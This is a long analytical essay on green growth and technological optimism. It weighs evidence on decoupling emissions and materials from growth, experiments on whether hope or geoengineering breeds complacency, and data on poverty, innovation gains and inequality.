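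Trade accounts for much of the apparent success in limiting material use. In one study in the review, which covered 186 countries from 1990 to 2008, each 1 percent of economic growth was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in domestic material use and a 0.6 percent rise in consumption-based material use. Japan's domestic use peaked in 1973 and then fell, but almost half of the materials it used came from abroad. Haberl and colleagues caution elsewhere that the gap between the two accounts is not simply the amount of pollution a country has moved overseas, because responsibility is hard to assign along a supply chain.

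They also found that economies had decoupled much more from the fuel they burn than from useful exergy, the energy that ends up doing work. All of a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do work, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C in a 20°C room can provide only 0.17 kilowatt-hours of it. Engineers have learned to get much more work from each tonne of coal, but people have mostly used the gain to do more work rather than to burn less coal.

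This matters for the finite-stock claim because a growing world economy that relied on a fixed stock would need absolute decoupling indefinitely. Absolute decoupling has not yet begun for materials as a whole.

The record on carbon dioxide is better and has improved since the review. The table lists several studies and the number of countries each classed as absolute decouplers.

| Study | What it counted | Countries and period | Absolute decouplers |
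|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of decoupling consumption-based CO2 emissions from economic growth* | Domestic emissions | 116 countries, 2015–2018 | 32 |
| The same study | Consumption-based emissions | 116 countries, 2015–2018 | 23 |
| Vogel and Hickel | Consumption-based emissions | 36 high-income countries, 2013–2019 | 11 |
| ECIU | Consumption-based emissions | 113 countries, 2015–2023 | 43 |
| Requena-i-Mora and Brockington | Consumption-based material use | 105 countries, 1970–2022 | 25 |

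The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British non-profit, published *10 Years Post-Paris* in 2025. Human Progress quotes its findings that the 43 countries produce more than 46 percent of world output and that another 40 achieved relative decoupling. Smeeton, in *Paris Agreement at ten*, reports that growth in world emissions slowed from 1.70 percent a year in the decade before the 2015 agreement to 0.32 percent a year since. But the same page gives the total rise since 2015 as 1.17 percent, which would be only about 0.12 percent a year. On either figure, emissions almost levelled off while the world economy grew by nearly 28 percent.

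Some individual successes are doubtful. Parrique, in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, disputes the case of Ireland, which ECIU lists as a consistent decoupler, and notes that the Irish state does not report absolute decoupling. Irish output is hard to interpret because multinational companies book profits there. It jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because such companies had moved patents and other assets to the country. Inflated output lowers emissions per dollar even if emissions stay the same.

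### Fast enough for what?

In *Is green growth happening?* (2023), Vogel and Hickel accepted that some rich countries had achieved absolute decoupling and asked whether it was fast enough. They counted only countries whose output rose every year from 2013 to 2019 and whose consumption-based emissions followed a sustained downward trend. The 11 that qualified cut emissions by an average of 1.6 percent a year. At those rates, they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95 percent.

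Vogel and Hickel calculated each country's share, by population, of the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries would have needed to be cutting emissions by an average of 30 percent a year by 2025. For a limit of 1.7°C, they would have needed to cut emissions more than eight times as fast as they did. Vogel and Hickel concluded that these countries had not achieved green growth, were very unlikely to do so, and should stop pursuing growth.

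The arithmetic supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Britain, the country closest to its target, cut emissions by 3.1 percent a year and emissions per dollar of output by 5.3 percent, a difference roughly equal to its economic growth. If its economy had not grown and emissions per dollar had fallen just as quickly, Britain would have cut emissions by 5.3 percent a year, about a third of the 16 percent it needed by 2025. Vogel and Hickel reply that their proposal should not be modelled this way. They want governments to shrink the most polluting and least necessary activities, such as private jets and cruises, and use the spare labour and factories to build clean energy sooner, so emissions per dollar would fall faster too. But they acknowledge that published plans of this kind for Britain, France and Germany still fall short of the 1.5°C shares.

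Requena-i-Mora and Brockington are more sceptical in the newest study of materials, *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (2026). They used the material footprint, a consumption-based measure that includes the materials needed to make imported goods. They found 25 countries whose material use had fallen as their economies grew, a pattern earlier studies with this measure had rarely found. But when they compared rich and poor countries year by year, they found no income level at which countries generally begin to use less material. They also reconstructed Britain's footprint back to 1875 and concluded that its recent fall was a temporary fluctuation in a long rise.

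That last conclusion is too strong. In a 147-year series, a real turning point in the past twenty years would also look like a small dip. A few more decades of data will make it easy to tell a turning point from a temporary dip, but adding earlier years to the series doesn't help. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington make a stronger argument when they cite earlier work that links the recent falls in some rich countries to the end of a housing boom. Construction uses enormous amounts of sand, gravel and cement, so a slump in building can look like a permanent change in how an economy works.

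### McAfee's peaks and the rebound effect

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case that rich countries have learned to prosper with less material. In *More from Less* (2019), he used USGS records to argue that the United States had passed its peak use of most materials. By 2015 Americans used over 15 percent less steel than at the peak, 32 percent less aluminium and 40 percent less copper, even as the economy kept growing.

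McAfee's main explanation is that materials cost money, so competing firms look for ways to use less. That is why drinks cans became thinner. Sometimes a new product replaces several old ones, as the smartphone replaced the camera, the calculator, the tape recorder and the alarm clock. For pollution and endangered species, he credits public pressure and responsive governments as well as markets.

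McAfee's figures share the weakness of domestic accounts. The USGS counts the steel that American firms buy, including imported steel, but not the steel inside an imported washing machine. If Americans buy Korean machines instead of ones made in Ohio, the country appears to use less steel. This shift cannot explain the whole decline in his figures, because American industry as a whole produced somewhat more in 2015 than in 2000. The 25 countries that Requena-i-Mora and Brockington identified support McAfee's general idea better than his own data do, because material footprints count the materials used to make imported goods.

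In a 2017 study, Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas examined 57 materials and technologies, from ammonia and polyester to transistors and solar panels. They found no case in which technical improvement alone had reduced the world's total use of a material. Use of some substances, such as asbestos and thallium, had fallen, but mostly because governments had restricted them as toxic. Wool use had also fallen because synthetic fibres had replaced it.

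They explained this with the rebound effect, which Jevons had described for coal. People use a more efficient product more because it is cheaper to use. A simplified version of their reasoning shows when total material use falls. Suppose engineers cut the material behind each unit of a service by 3 percent a year, and its price falls by the same 3 percent. If people buy 0.5 percent more for every 1 percent drop in price, the lower price raises demand by 1.5 percent a year. If incomes also grow by 2 percent a year and demand grows with them, total demand rises by 3.5 percent and material use grows by about 0.5 percent a year. If people instead buy only 0.2 percent more for every 1 percent drop in price, total demand rises by 2.6 percent and material use shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year.

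The two findings are compatible. McAfee studied a rich country where most families already have a fridge and a car, so lower prices do not make them buy many more. Magee and Devezas studied the whole world, where billions of people are still buying their first. World material use is still rising, and the climate and rivers respond to that total, though an optimist can hope it will level off as poorer countries catch up.

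### Ozone, sulphur and solar power

Optimists can point to several kinds of damage that people have reduced while the economy grew. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

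Replacing CFCs required invention, and firms worked on it when they expected regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as a treaty came closer. The substitutes cost more, and no customer wanted them for their own sake. Globaïa credits the ozone layer's recovery to the ban. A follower of Deutsch could fairly reply that the treaty was itself knowledge, since diplomats had to work out how to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside it and how to pay for poorer countries to comply. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

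Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations causes acid rain and damages lungs. In 1990 the US Congress capped power stations' total emissions and let their owners trade permits, which gave the pollution a price. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that these emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity from coal rose by 25 percent. Haberl and colleagues call this kind of change impact decoupling, because the damage falls even if people go on using the resource.

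Part of the fall came from earlier railway deregulation, which had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations further east, rather than from new, cleaner equipment. That is a point in favour of freer markets. But the law did change what inventors worked on. Before 1990, regulators required new power stations to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. The economist David Popp found in 2003 that inventors in that period made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. Once every tonne removed saved the owner a permit, inventors made scrubbers that removed more.

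The price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to about 30 cents in the early 2020s. In a 2018 article, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed the largest part of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to public and private research, with larger factories becoming nearly as important after 2001. But firms did much of that research, and built those factories, because governments had created a market. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and engineers learned from each expansion how to make the next panels more cheaply. This makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly between invention and subsidy.

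In sunny places, solar power is now often the cheapest way to generate electricity, so people buy panels even where nobody charges for carbon dioxide. A scrubber, by contrast, only adds to the cost of running a power station, so an owner would save money by switching it off if the law allowed it.

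## What experiments and surveys show about optimism and environmental action

Power station owners run their scrubbers because the law requires it, and lawmakers act partly on what they and their voters expect technology to do. Critics say that technological optimism, the view that technology will or can bring about a much better future, encourages people to delay such laws.

They make two separate charges. The complacency charge is that people who expect technology to solve a problem become less willing to pay, vote or change their habits to deal with it now. The excuse charge is that people who profit from delay can justify it by pointing to a future technology, even if nobody else becomes less willing to act. Suppose a government plans a law that would make a copper mine pay for poisoning a river, and the owner announces that a clean process will be ready in ten years. The complacency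 charge applies if voters then lose interest in the law, and the excuse charge applies if they still want it but the minister agrees to wait.

Many optimists believe that people are more willing to act when they have hope and feel able to succeed. *Can you picture it* (2025) describes a dispute among researchers. Some warn that frightening messages make climate change seem insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others think that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent. The effect of hope may depend largely on what people hope for. Hoping that a pump will keep a flood out gives someone a reason to switch it on, while hoping that the rain will stop does not.

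### Andreessen's manifesto

Critics most often target *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the American technology investor Marc Andreessen. He listed Simon and Deutsch among his "patron saints" and declared that more technology can solve any material problem. He thinks a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names that include "sustainability", "social responsibility", "the limits of growth" and the Precautionary Principle, which tells governments to guard against serious harm before scientists are certain of it. He called the ideas behind the campaign "zombie ideas" and said many of them derive from Communism.

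Andreessen's passages on energy and nature suggest why he opposes sustainability, though he doesn't argue against it directly. He believes that technologically advanced societies improve the environment and stagnant ones ruin it. He also thinks nuclear fission could already supply almost unlimited energy without emissions, and that the Precautionary Principle prevented this. On this view, people who campaign for caution end up harming nature.

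His best argument is about nuclear power. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, so a country that burns coal instead of building them does more damage. But he is wrong that people invented the Precautionary Principle to stop nuclear power, since historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s.

His other evidence is weaker. He writes that Americans emit less carbon per person than a century ago, "even without nuclear power". But reactors supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and the country's total emissions have more than doubled because the population has tripled. He also cites the Aral Sea as an example of Soviet ruin, but Soviet engineers drained it with canals and pumps, so it is better evidence against central planning than against stagnation.

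Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. If today's population used 1,000 times as much energy per person as Americans do now, it would release heat equal to about 60 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. He does expect people to settle other planets, but he doesn't mention waste heat.

The complacency charge does not fit the manifesto well, because Andreessen wants people to build reactors now, but the excuse charge fits better. Four days after Andreessen published the manifesto, Robert Bradley (2023) used it to argue against "futile, costly climate policy" in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, a post on a free-market energy blog. Bradley also called carbon dioxide a "false pollutant", which Andreessen did not, so Bradley was probably citing the manifesto for a view he already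 held. The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* adds that Andreessen treats building as worthwhile without saying what it is for. Someone who agrees with him could therefore campaign for reactors or only against regulation.

### Hopeful and alarming messages

In 2014, world carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would motivate people. They gave 431 participants an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, so it motivated them less to cut emissions. It also did not make them feel more able to succeed.

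This supports the complacency charge, but only indirectly. The message was about progress people had already made, not about a technology that would save them later. And since the main comparison was between good news and bad news, the difference could come more from bad news motivating people than from good news relaxing them. The experiment was also small, with about 144 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) or more.

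*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a later review of 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, found much smaller effects. Engagement included taking action, intending to act and supporting climate policies. In the 24 studies that tried to make people more hopeful, engagement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. The average person who got a hopeful message was therefore more engaged than about 53 percent of those who didn't. An experiment would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

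The review's messages about society's ability to deal with climate change come closest to technological optimism. They raised engagement by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experiments with longer, more involved activities found a gain of 0.49, but there were only two, too few to rely on. Nearly all the studies measured engagement immediately afterwards, so they cannot show whether hope or complacency lasts.

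Researchers have since run much larger experiments, often called megastudies, to test many messages at once. According to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), nearly 250 researchers recruited more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Alarming messages raised willingness to share climate information by 12 percent. But none of the messages made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and some made them do less. Researchers who tested such messages wrote in Scientific American that they were disappointed to find no "silver bullet".

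*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none raised donations. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters with 1,654 American parents and found no detectable effect on donations or on support for a package of policies that included high taxes on coal and oil.

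Positive messages worked better when they were about what people could achieve together. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for climate action. The Stanford Daily reports that positive messaging was the most effective (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026).

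This result is compatible with Hornsey and Fielding's. People who hear that emissions have stopped growing may think someone else is handling the problem, while a message about acting together gives them something to do. But *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020), an article for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment that found signs that appeals with a pessimistic ending may engage people more than those with an optimistic one.

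### Learning about a technological fix

The complacency charge is mostly about new technology, and researchers have tested it with carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example with trees or machines. Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

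People may care less about preventing warming if they see geoengineering as insurance against it. Researchers call this effect moral hazard, a term from insurance. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shopkeeper who takes less care over locking up because he has good insurance against theft.

Early experiments gave conflicting results. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) cites one by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. The size of the reduction depended on how the text described geoengineering. In a German experiment, reading about solar geoengineering made people more willing to spend money on cutting emissions, perhaps because the idea of dimming the Sun frightened them.

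Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo thought differences in method explained some of the conflict, so they designed a more careful test. They told 2,284 Americans only that the study was about current topics. Everyone read texts on abortion and gene editing, plus a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then give the money to a climate charity, give it to another charity, or keep it.

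| Result | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect compared with reading about racism. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that reading about geoengineering changed the chance of giving to the climate charity by less than 5 percentage points and support for a carbon tax by less than 0.21 points on the five-point scale.

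Another comparison in the table gives critics slightly more support. People who read about solar geoengineering were less likely to say they would reduce their own emissions than people who read about ordinary cuts. The gap is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce one this large about once in 200 trials. This could mean that an article about geoengineering does harm when it replaces one about cutting emissions. But this is only one of several possible comparisons, and there was no similar gap in donations or petition clicks.

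Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested real behaviour on a larger scale. They paid for Facebook adverts for an American environmental group, which reached about 340,000 users. Some adverts presented solar geoengineering or carbon removal, and others presented ordinary climate action. In the first experiment, 1.88 percent of users liked the group's page, and those who saw solar geoengineering in a balanced advert were about as likely to do so as the rest. Only extreme messages or messengers made a difference. Liking a page is a small action, as Merk and Wagner acknowledge, and it is a weak sign of support for a carbon tax.

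Later experiments on carbon removal also found smaller effects. In 2017, Raimi and three colleagues reported that reading about some forms of it made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions. The same four researchers found very small effects or none in two more experiments for a 2022 article, which the Ford School summarises in *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022).

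These experiments give little support to the charge that reading a short, balanced text makes people complacent. They don't test what would happen after years of advertising, or once a technology was visibly working. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, found that most people know little about carbon removal and warned that the opinions they express in surveys could easily change.

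### Surveys of technological optimists

In 2020 Maaz Gardezi and J. Gordon Arbuckle reported on a survey of nearly 5,000 grain farmers in the American Midwest. Farmers with more faith in human ingenuity were less supportive of adapting to climate change and more inclined to put it off, as critics of technological optimism expect.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* combined surveys and found that the link between hope and engagement depended on the kind of hope. People who felt hopeful about taking action themselves were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). People who felt hopeful because they thought climate change was not a problem were less engaged (−0.40). Hope about climate change in general had a weak positive link with engagement (0.13).

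Neither the farmers' answers nor these correlations show whether optimism or inaction came first. A farmer might put off planting hardier crops because he trusts seed companies to solve the problem. Or he might put it off because of the expense, then tell himself that seed companies will solve the problem. His politics might also explain both, if he distrusts government programmes and admires private inventors. All 22 purely correlational studies in the review questioned people only once, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

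Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, then at Duke University, showed in 2014 that people's views of a solution can affect whether they accept the problem. They gave Americans the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures, paired with different policies. When the policy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market technology. People who accept the forecast may still not pay to prevent the warming, but those who reject it have little apparent reason to pay.

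Technological optimism may also affect some people more than others. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, British researchers asked people whether the prospect of geoengineering would make them less motivated to change their own behaviour. Those who were sceptical about climate change, or who cared more about wealth and status, were more likely to say yes. But people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour, and sceptics may have had little motivation to lose. In *Climate beliefs, climate technologies and transformation pathways*, Fritz, Baum and colleagues examined views of climate technologies alongside beliefs about climate change in 22 countries, whereas most of the experiments used American samples. To find out whether optimism changes behaviour, researchers would still need to question the same people repeatedly, or change some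 people's optimism and follow them for months.

### Arguments and promises that delay action

The charge that optimism is an excuse for delay is aimed at politicians, companies and campaigners, so researchers have studied what they say and do. "Discourses of Climate Delay", a 2020 paper by William Lamb and nine colleagues, lists 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. One is technological optimism, the claim that governments should concentrate on technologies that will make cutting emissions easy. Others are that other countries should act first, that people should do their bit as individuals, and that a policy would hurt the poor. The list also includes "doomism", the belief that it is too late to do anything, so the pessimism that optimists complain about can also be an excuse for delay.

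Lamb and colleagues started from arguments they had noticed in their own research. Their list helps people recognise these arguments, but it does not show how often people use each one or whether it changes any decisions. An argument on the list can also be correct. For example, anyone who promised in 2000 that solar panels would become very cheap was right. Lamb and colleagues accept that these arguments often contain some truth and that people can make them in good faith. It might be fairer to judge speakers by whether they support any action before the technology arrives. Andreessen supports nuclear power, but not limits on emissions.

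In a 2020 article, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University divided the history of climate policy since the early 1990s into five phases. Governments aimed first to stabilise emissions, then to cut them by a percentage, then to limit carbon dioxide in the air, then total emissions over time, and finally temperature. In each phase, policymakers relied on new promises about technologies, including nuclear power, carbon capture at power stations, and later the removal of carbon from the air. McLaren and Markusson argue that the technologies fell short of what their supporters promised, and that each new promise let governments put off action again.

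Carbon capture supports them. Plants around the world captured roughly 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the mid-2020s, a little over 0.1% of fossil fuel emissions.

A promise to remove carbon dioxide later can delay action without changing anyone's attitudes. Suppose the world can emit another 400 billion tonnes without passing its temperature limit, and is emitting 40 billion a year. The allowance lasts ten years. If planners assume that machines will later remove 200 billion tonnes, it lasts fifteen. If the world emits for all fifteen years and the removal never happens, it will have emitted 200 billion tonnes too much.

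Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the promises, which weakens this history. Cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular, so they might have delayed anyway and used technology to explain the delay afterwards. McLaren and Markusson also concentrate on technologies that disappointed. Solar panels were promised too, and governments that subsidised them sped up their arrival.

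Research can also reduce enthusiasm for a technology rather than promote it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that more plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Critics feared that field trials would create a moral hazard. Instead, more than a dozen trials raised doubts about whether it worked and concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other methods. This is only one example, and it favours the article's argument.

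Gunderson (2018), in *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, asked whose interests it serves to present geoengineering as a fallback if emissions cuts fail. The fallback clearly suits fossil fuel companies, but a researcher would need evidence such as lobbying records to show that they promote it or use it as an excuse. Bellamy and colleagues found that most newspaper articles about carbon removal emphasise the need to cut emissions and do not offer it as an alternative.

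### Voters, governments and companies

In both the experiments and the policy histories, the way people present a technology matters. Raimi and colleagues found that how a technology was described affected support for cutting emissions, but Merk and Wagner found effects only with extreme messages or messengers. Lamb and colleagues object to using future technology as a reason not to act now, which is different from mentioning it as part of a plan.

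Studies disagree about how much technological promises delay environmental action. McLaren and Markusson think they have delayed it for decades, but the larger recent experiments found almost no effect on the public. Both could be right, because the experiments test whether promises make the public complacent, while a policy history mostly shows whether promises are used as excuses for inaction. Wagner drew a similar distinction in Anthropocene's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), saying that public opinion matters less than what vested interests want.

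Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a game in which Andrews, Delton and Kline had some players act as citizens facing a climate disaster and others as policymakers. The citizens did not become complacent when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. Real policymakers who make the same mistake might hold back a useful technology because they fear it will make the public complacent.

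Governments could also change their policies in response to a technology that actually works. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model in which solar geoengineering reliably cools the planet. The best carbon tax is then lower, people emit more, and the change to green energy slows. Geoengineering also holds back research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with just over 420 today. When the model includes a risk that the cooling suddenly stops, this research recovers, because only removal can deal with the carbon dioxide that has built up.

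In this model, the government cuts emissions less because cooling reduces the damage from each tonne, not because it is complacent or looking for an excuse. Whether that is wise depends on how long the cooling will last. The charge of complacency is most serious when people relax because of a cooling technology that nobody has built.

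## What the evidence on inequality shows

Critics also accuse optimists of ignoring who benefits from new technology. On Cato Unbound, Katherine Trebeck, who argues for a "wellbeing economy", told Tupy and Pooley that many of their signs of progress were averages, which can rise while some people gain nothing.

The accusation raises three questions: whether innovation makes the poorest people better off, whether it widens the gap between rich and poor, and whether talk of abundance crowds out talk of sharing. The answers can differ. If a poor family's income rises from $2 a day to $4 while a rich family's rises from $200 to $500, the poor family lives much better, but the rich family now earns 125 times as much instead of 100 times. These incomes don't show whether politicians have lost interest in sharing the gains.

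### How far extreme poverty has fallen

The share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from about 60 percent in 1950 to about 10 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, even though the world's population grew by about 3 billion.

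The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day. It uses household surveys of what people consume or earn, and converts the answers into dollars that buy the same amount in every country. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 and revised its estimates of people's incomes, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable (Our World in Data). The bank's September update (World Bank, 2026) gives a rate of 10.1 percent for 2024 and, based on forecasts of economic growth, a projected rate of 9.8 percent for 2026.

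The early figures are much rougher. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* extrapolates back to 1950 from national economic growth, using strong assumptions about how much of that growth reaches the poor. The 1950 figure therefore can't be used as evidence that growth reaches the poor, because this is already assumed in the calculation.

Most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 happened in two countries. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, and India began to make rapid progress about a decade later. Without them, the fall is much smaller. Both countries relied heavily on methods already known elsewhere, such as high-yielding seeds, fertiliser and factory machinery, which fits the theory that ideas are non-rival. But many of those techniques had existed for decades, so changes in government policy explain the timing better than invention does.

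Progress against extreme poverty has since stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the rate has not changed since 2019, and that 243 million fewer people would be poor had it kept falling as it did from 2000 to 2013. Invention has continued since 2019, but more than half of the extremely poor now live in nine economies, and war, debt, the pandemic and bad weather have hit the poorest countries hardest. New knowledge elsewhere does little for people whose own economies are not growing.

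The bank also reports that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70 percent since 1990, but by only 10 percent among people in extreme poverty (World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*). The comparison exaggerates how badly poor people have done. Someone whose consumption doubled from $1.80 a day to $3.60 is no longer counted as extremely poor, so the group's average, which can never exceed $3, leaves out that gain.

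Growth at each income level is a better guide. Between 2000 and 2019, poorer households in sub-Saharan Africa gained faster in percentage terms than richer ones, though their gains in dollars were small. From 2019 to 2025, the poorest households there gained almost nothing, while poor households in South Asia continued to do well.

By the World Bank's estimate, if poor economies grew enough to lift everyone above the line, the world's emissions would rise by under 5 percent.

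### What low earners can buy

Tupy and Pooley also calculated time prices for two groups of American workers, dividing the price of Ehrlich's five metals by hourly pay. Between 1900 and 2018 the time price fell by 89.2 percent for blue-collar workers and by 82.6 percent for unskilled workers. An hour's work in 2018 therefore bought blue-collar workers 9.26 times as much metal as in 1900, and unskilled workers 5.75 times as much.

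Blue-collar and unskilled workers both gained a great deal, and the gap between them grew. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the blue-collar series measures compensation, which normally includes benefits such as health insurance, while the unskilled series measures only wages. The basket also includes commodities such as tungsten, on which few people spend much, and leaves out rent, which takes a large part of low earners' income in rich countries.

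Pooley's best example is rice, whose time price has fallen by 87.2 percent since 1960. He argues that cheaper food helps the poor most because they spend a larger share of their income on it. If a poor family spends 60 percent of its income on food and a rich one spends 10 percent, halving the price of food frees 30 percent of the poor family's income and 5 percent of the rich family's.

This holds for people who buy their food. A farmer who grows twice as much rice and sells it at half the price earns the same as before, and a farmer whose harvest has not grown earns half as much at that price. The time price also depends on whose pay the calculation uses. If the real price of rice stays the same while average pay quadruples, its time price at average pay falls by 75 percent. For a labourer whose pay rose by half, it falls by a third. Pooley applies his figure to people in developing countries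 without giving their wages.

### How much of the gain innovators keep

Free-market writers often cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the benefits of their innovations. Cafe Hayek (2018) adds that the other 98 percent goes to the general public.

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how Nordhaus reached the figure. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. If innovators kept most of the gain from an improvement, their profits would rise and prices would fall relatively little. Using data on American businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators capture 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and that these extra profits then shrink by 20 percent a year as rivals copy or improve on the idea.

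Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor earns $7 in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. If a dollar a year from now is worth about 9 percent less than a dollar today, the savings are worth about $1,200 now and the inventor's profits about $26, or 2.2 percent of the savings.

The estimate is good evidence that competition passes most gains on to customers. But it is an average over industries, and the NBER notes that firms with strong patents, such as drug companies, may keep a large share. It also doesn't show how the remaining 98 percent is divided. People who can't afford a product get none of the saving, and workers whose jobs the product replaces may lose more than they save as customers.

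A small share of a huge gain can also make a few people very rich. If an invention is worth $100 billion and ten founders keep 2.2 percent, each gets $220 million. The rest, shared equally, would give everyone alive about $12. Even if Nordhaus is right about the percentage, the invention would still widen the wealth gap.

### Gaps in income and wealth

According to the *Executive Summary* of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, the best-paid tenth of people earn more than everyone else combined, and the poorest half receive less than 10 percent of world income. Wealth is more concentrated, with the richest tenth owning three quarters of it and the poorest half 2 percent. Fewer than 60,000 people, the richest 0.001 percent, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. This group's share of world wealth has grown from almost 4 percent in 1995 to over 6 percent.

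Since the 1990s the poorest half have grown wealthier but fallen further behind the richest. The largest fortunes have grown by about 8 percent a year, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorest half. Over thirty years, wealth multiplies by ten at 8 percent a year and roughly triples at 4 percent.

Pooley cites the economist Branko Milanovic for the opposite trend, a fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.61 in 1980 to 0.45 in 2017. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. But this version compares countries' average incomes, weighted by population. It treats everyone in China as earning the Chinese average, so it reflects China catching up with America but not the growing gap between Shanghai and the Chinese countryside.

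None of these figures separates fortunes that came from innovation from those that came from land, inheritance or monopoly, so they can't show how much innovation widens gaps. Policy also affects inequality, with taxes and benefits cutting income gaps by more than 30 percent in Europe and North America, according to the World Inequality Lab.

Unequal schooling adds to Kenny's concern about who gets the chance to innovate. Average education spending per child in 2025 was about €220 in sub-Saharan Africa and €7,430 in Europe, after adjusting for local prices.

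### When wages lag behind productivity

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically raise wages. They call the belief that it does the "productivity bandwagon". In their view, technology raises wages only if it makes additional workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

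Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day. A machine then lets two people make 200 metres, but a third person would add nothing. Output per worker has risen from 10 metres to 100, yet the owner has no reason to hire more people or raise wages. If the machine instead lets each additional worker make 20 metres, factory owners will compete for workers and wages will rise.

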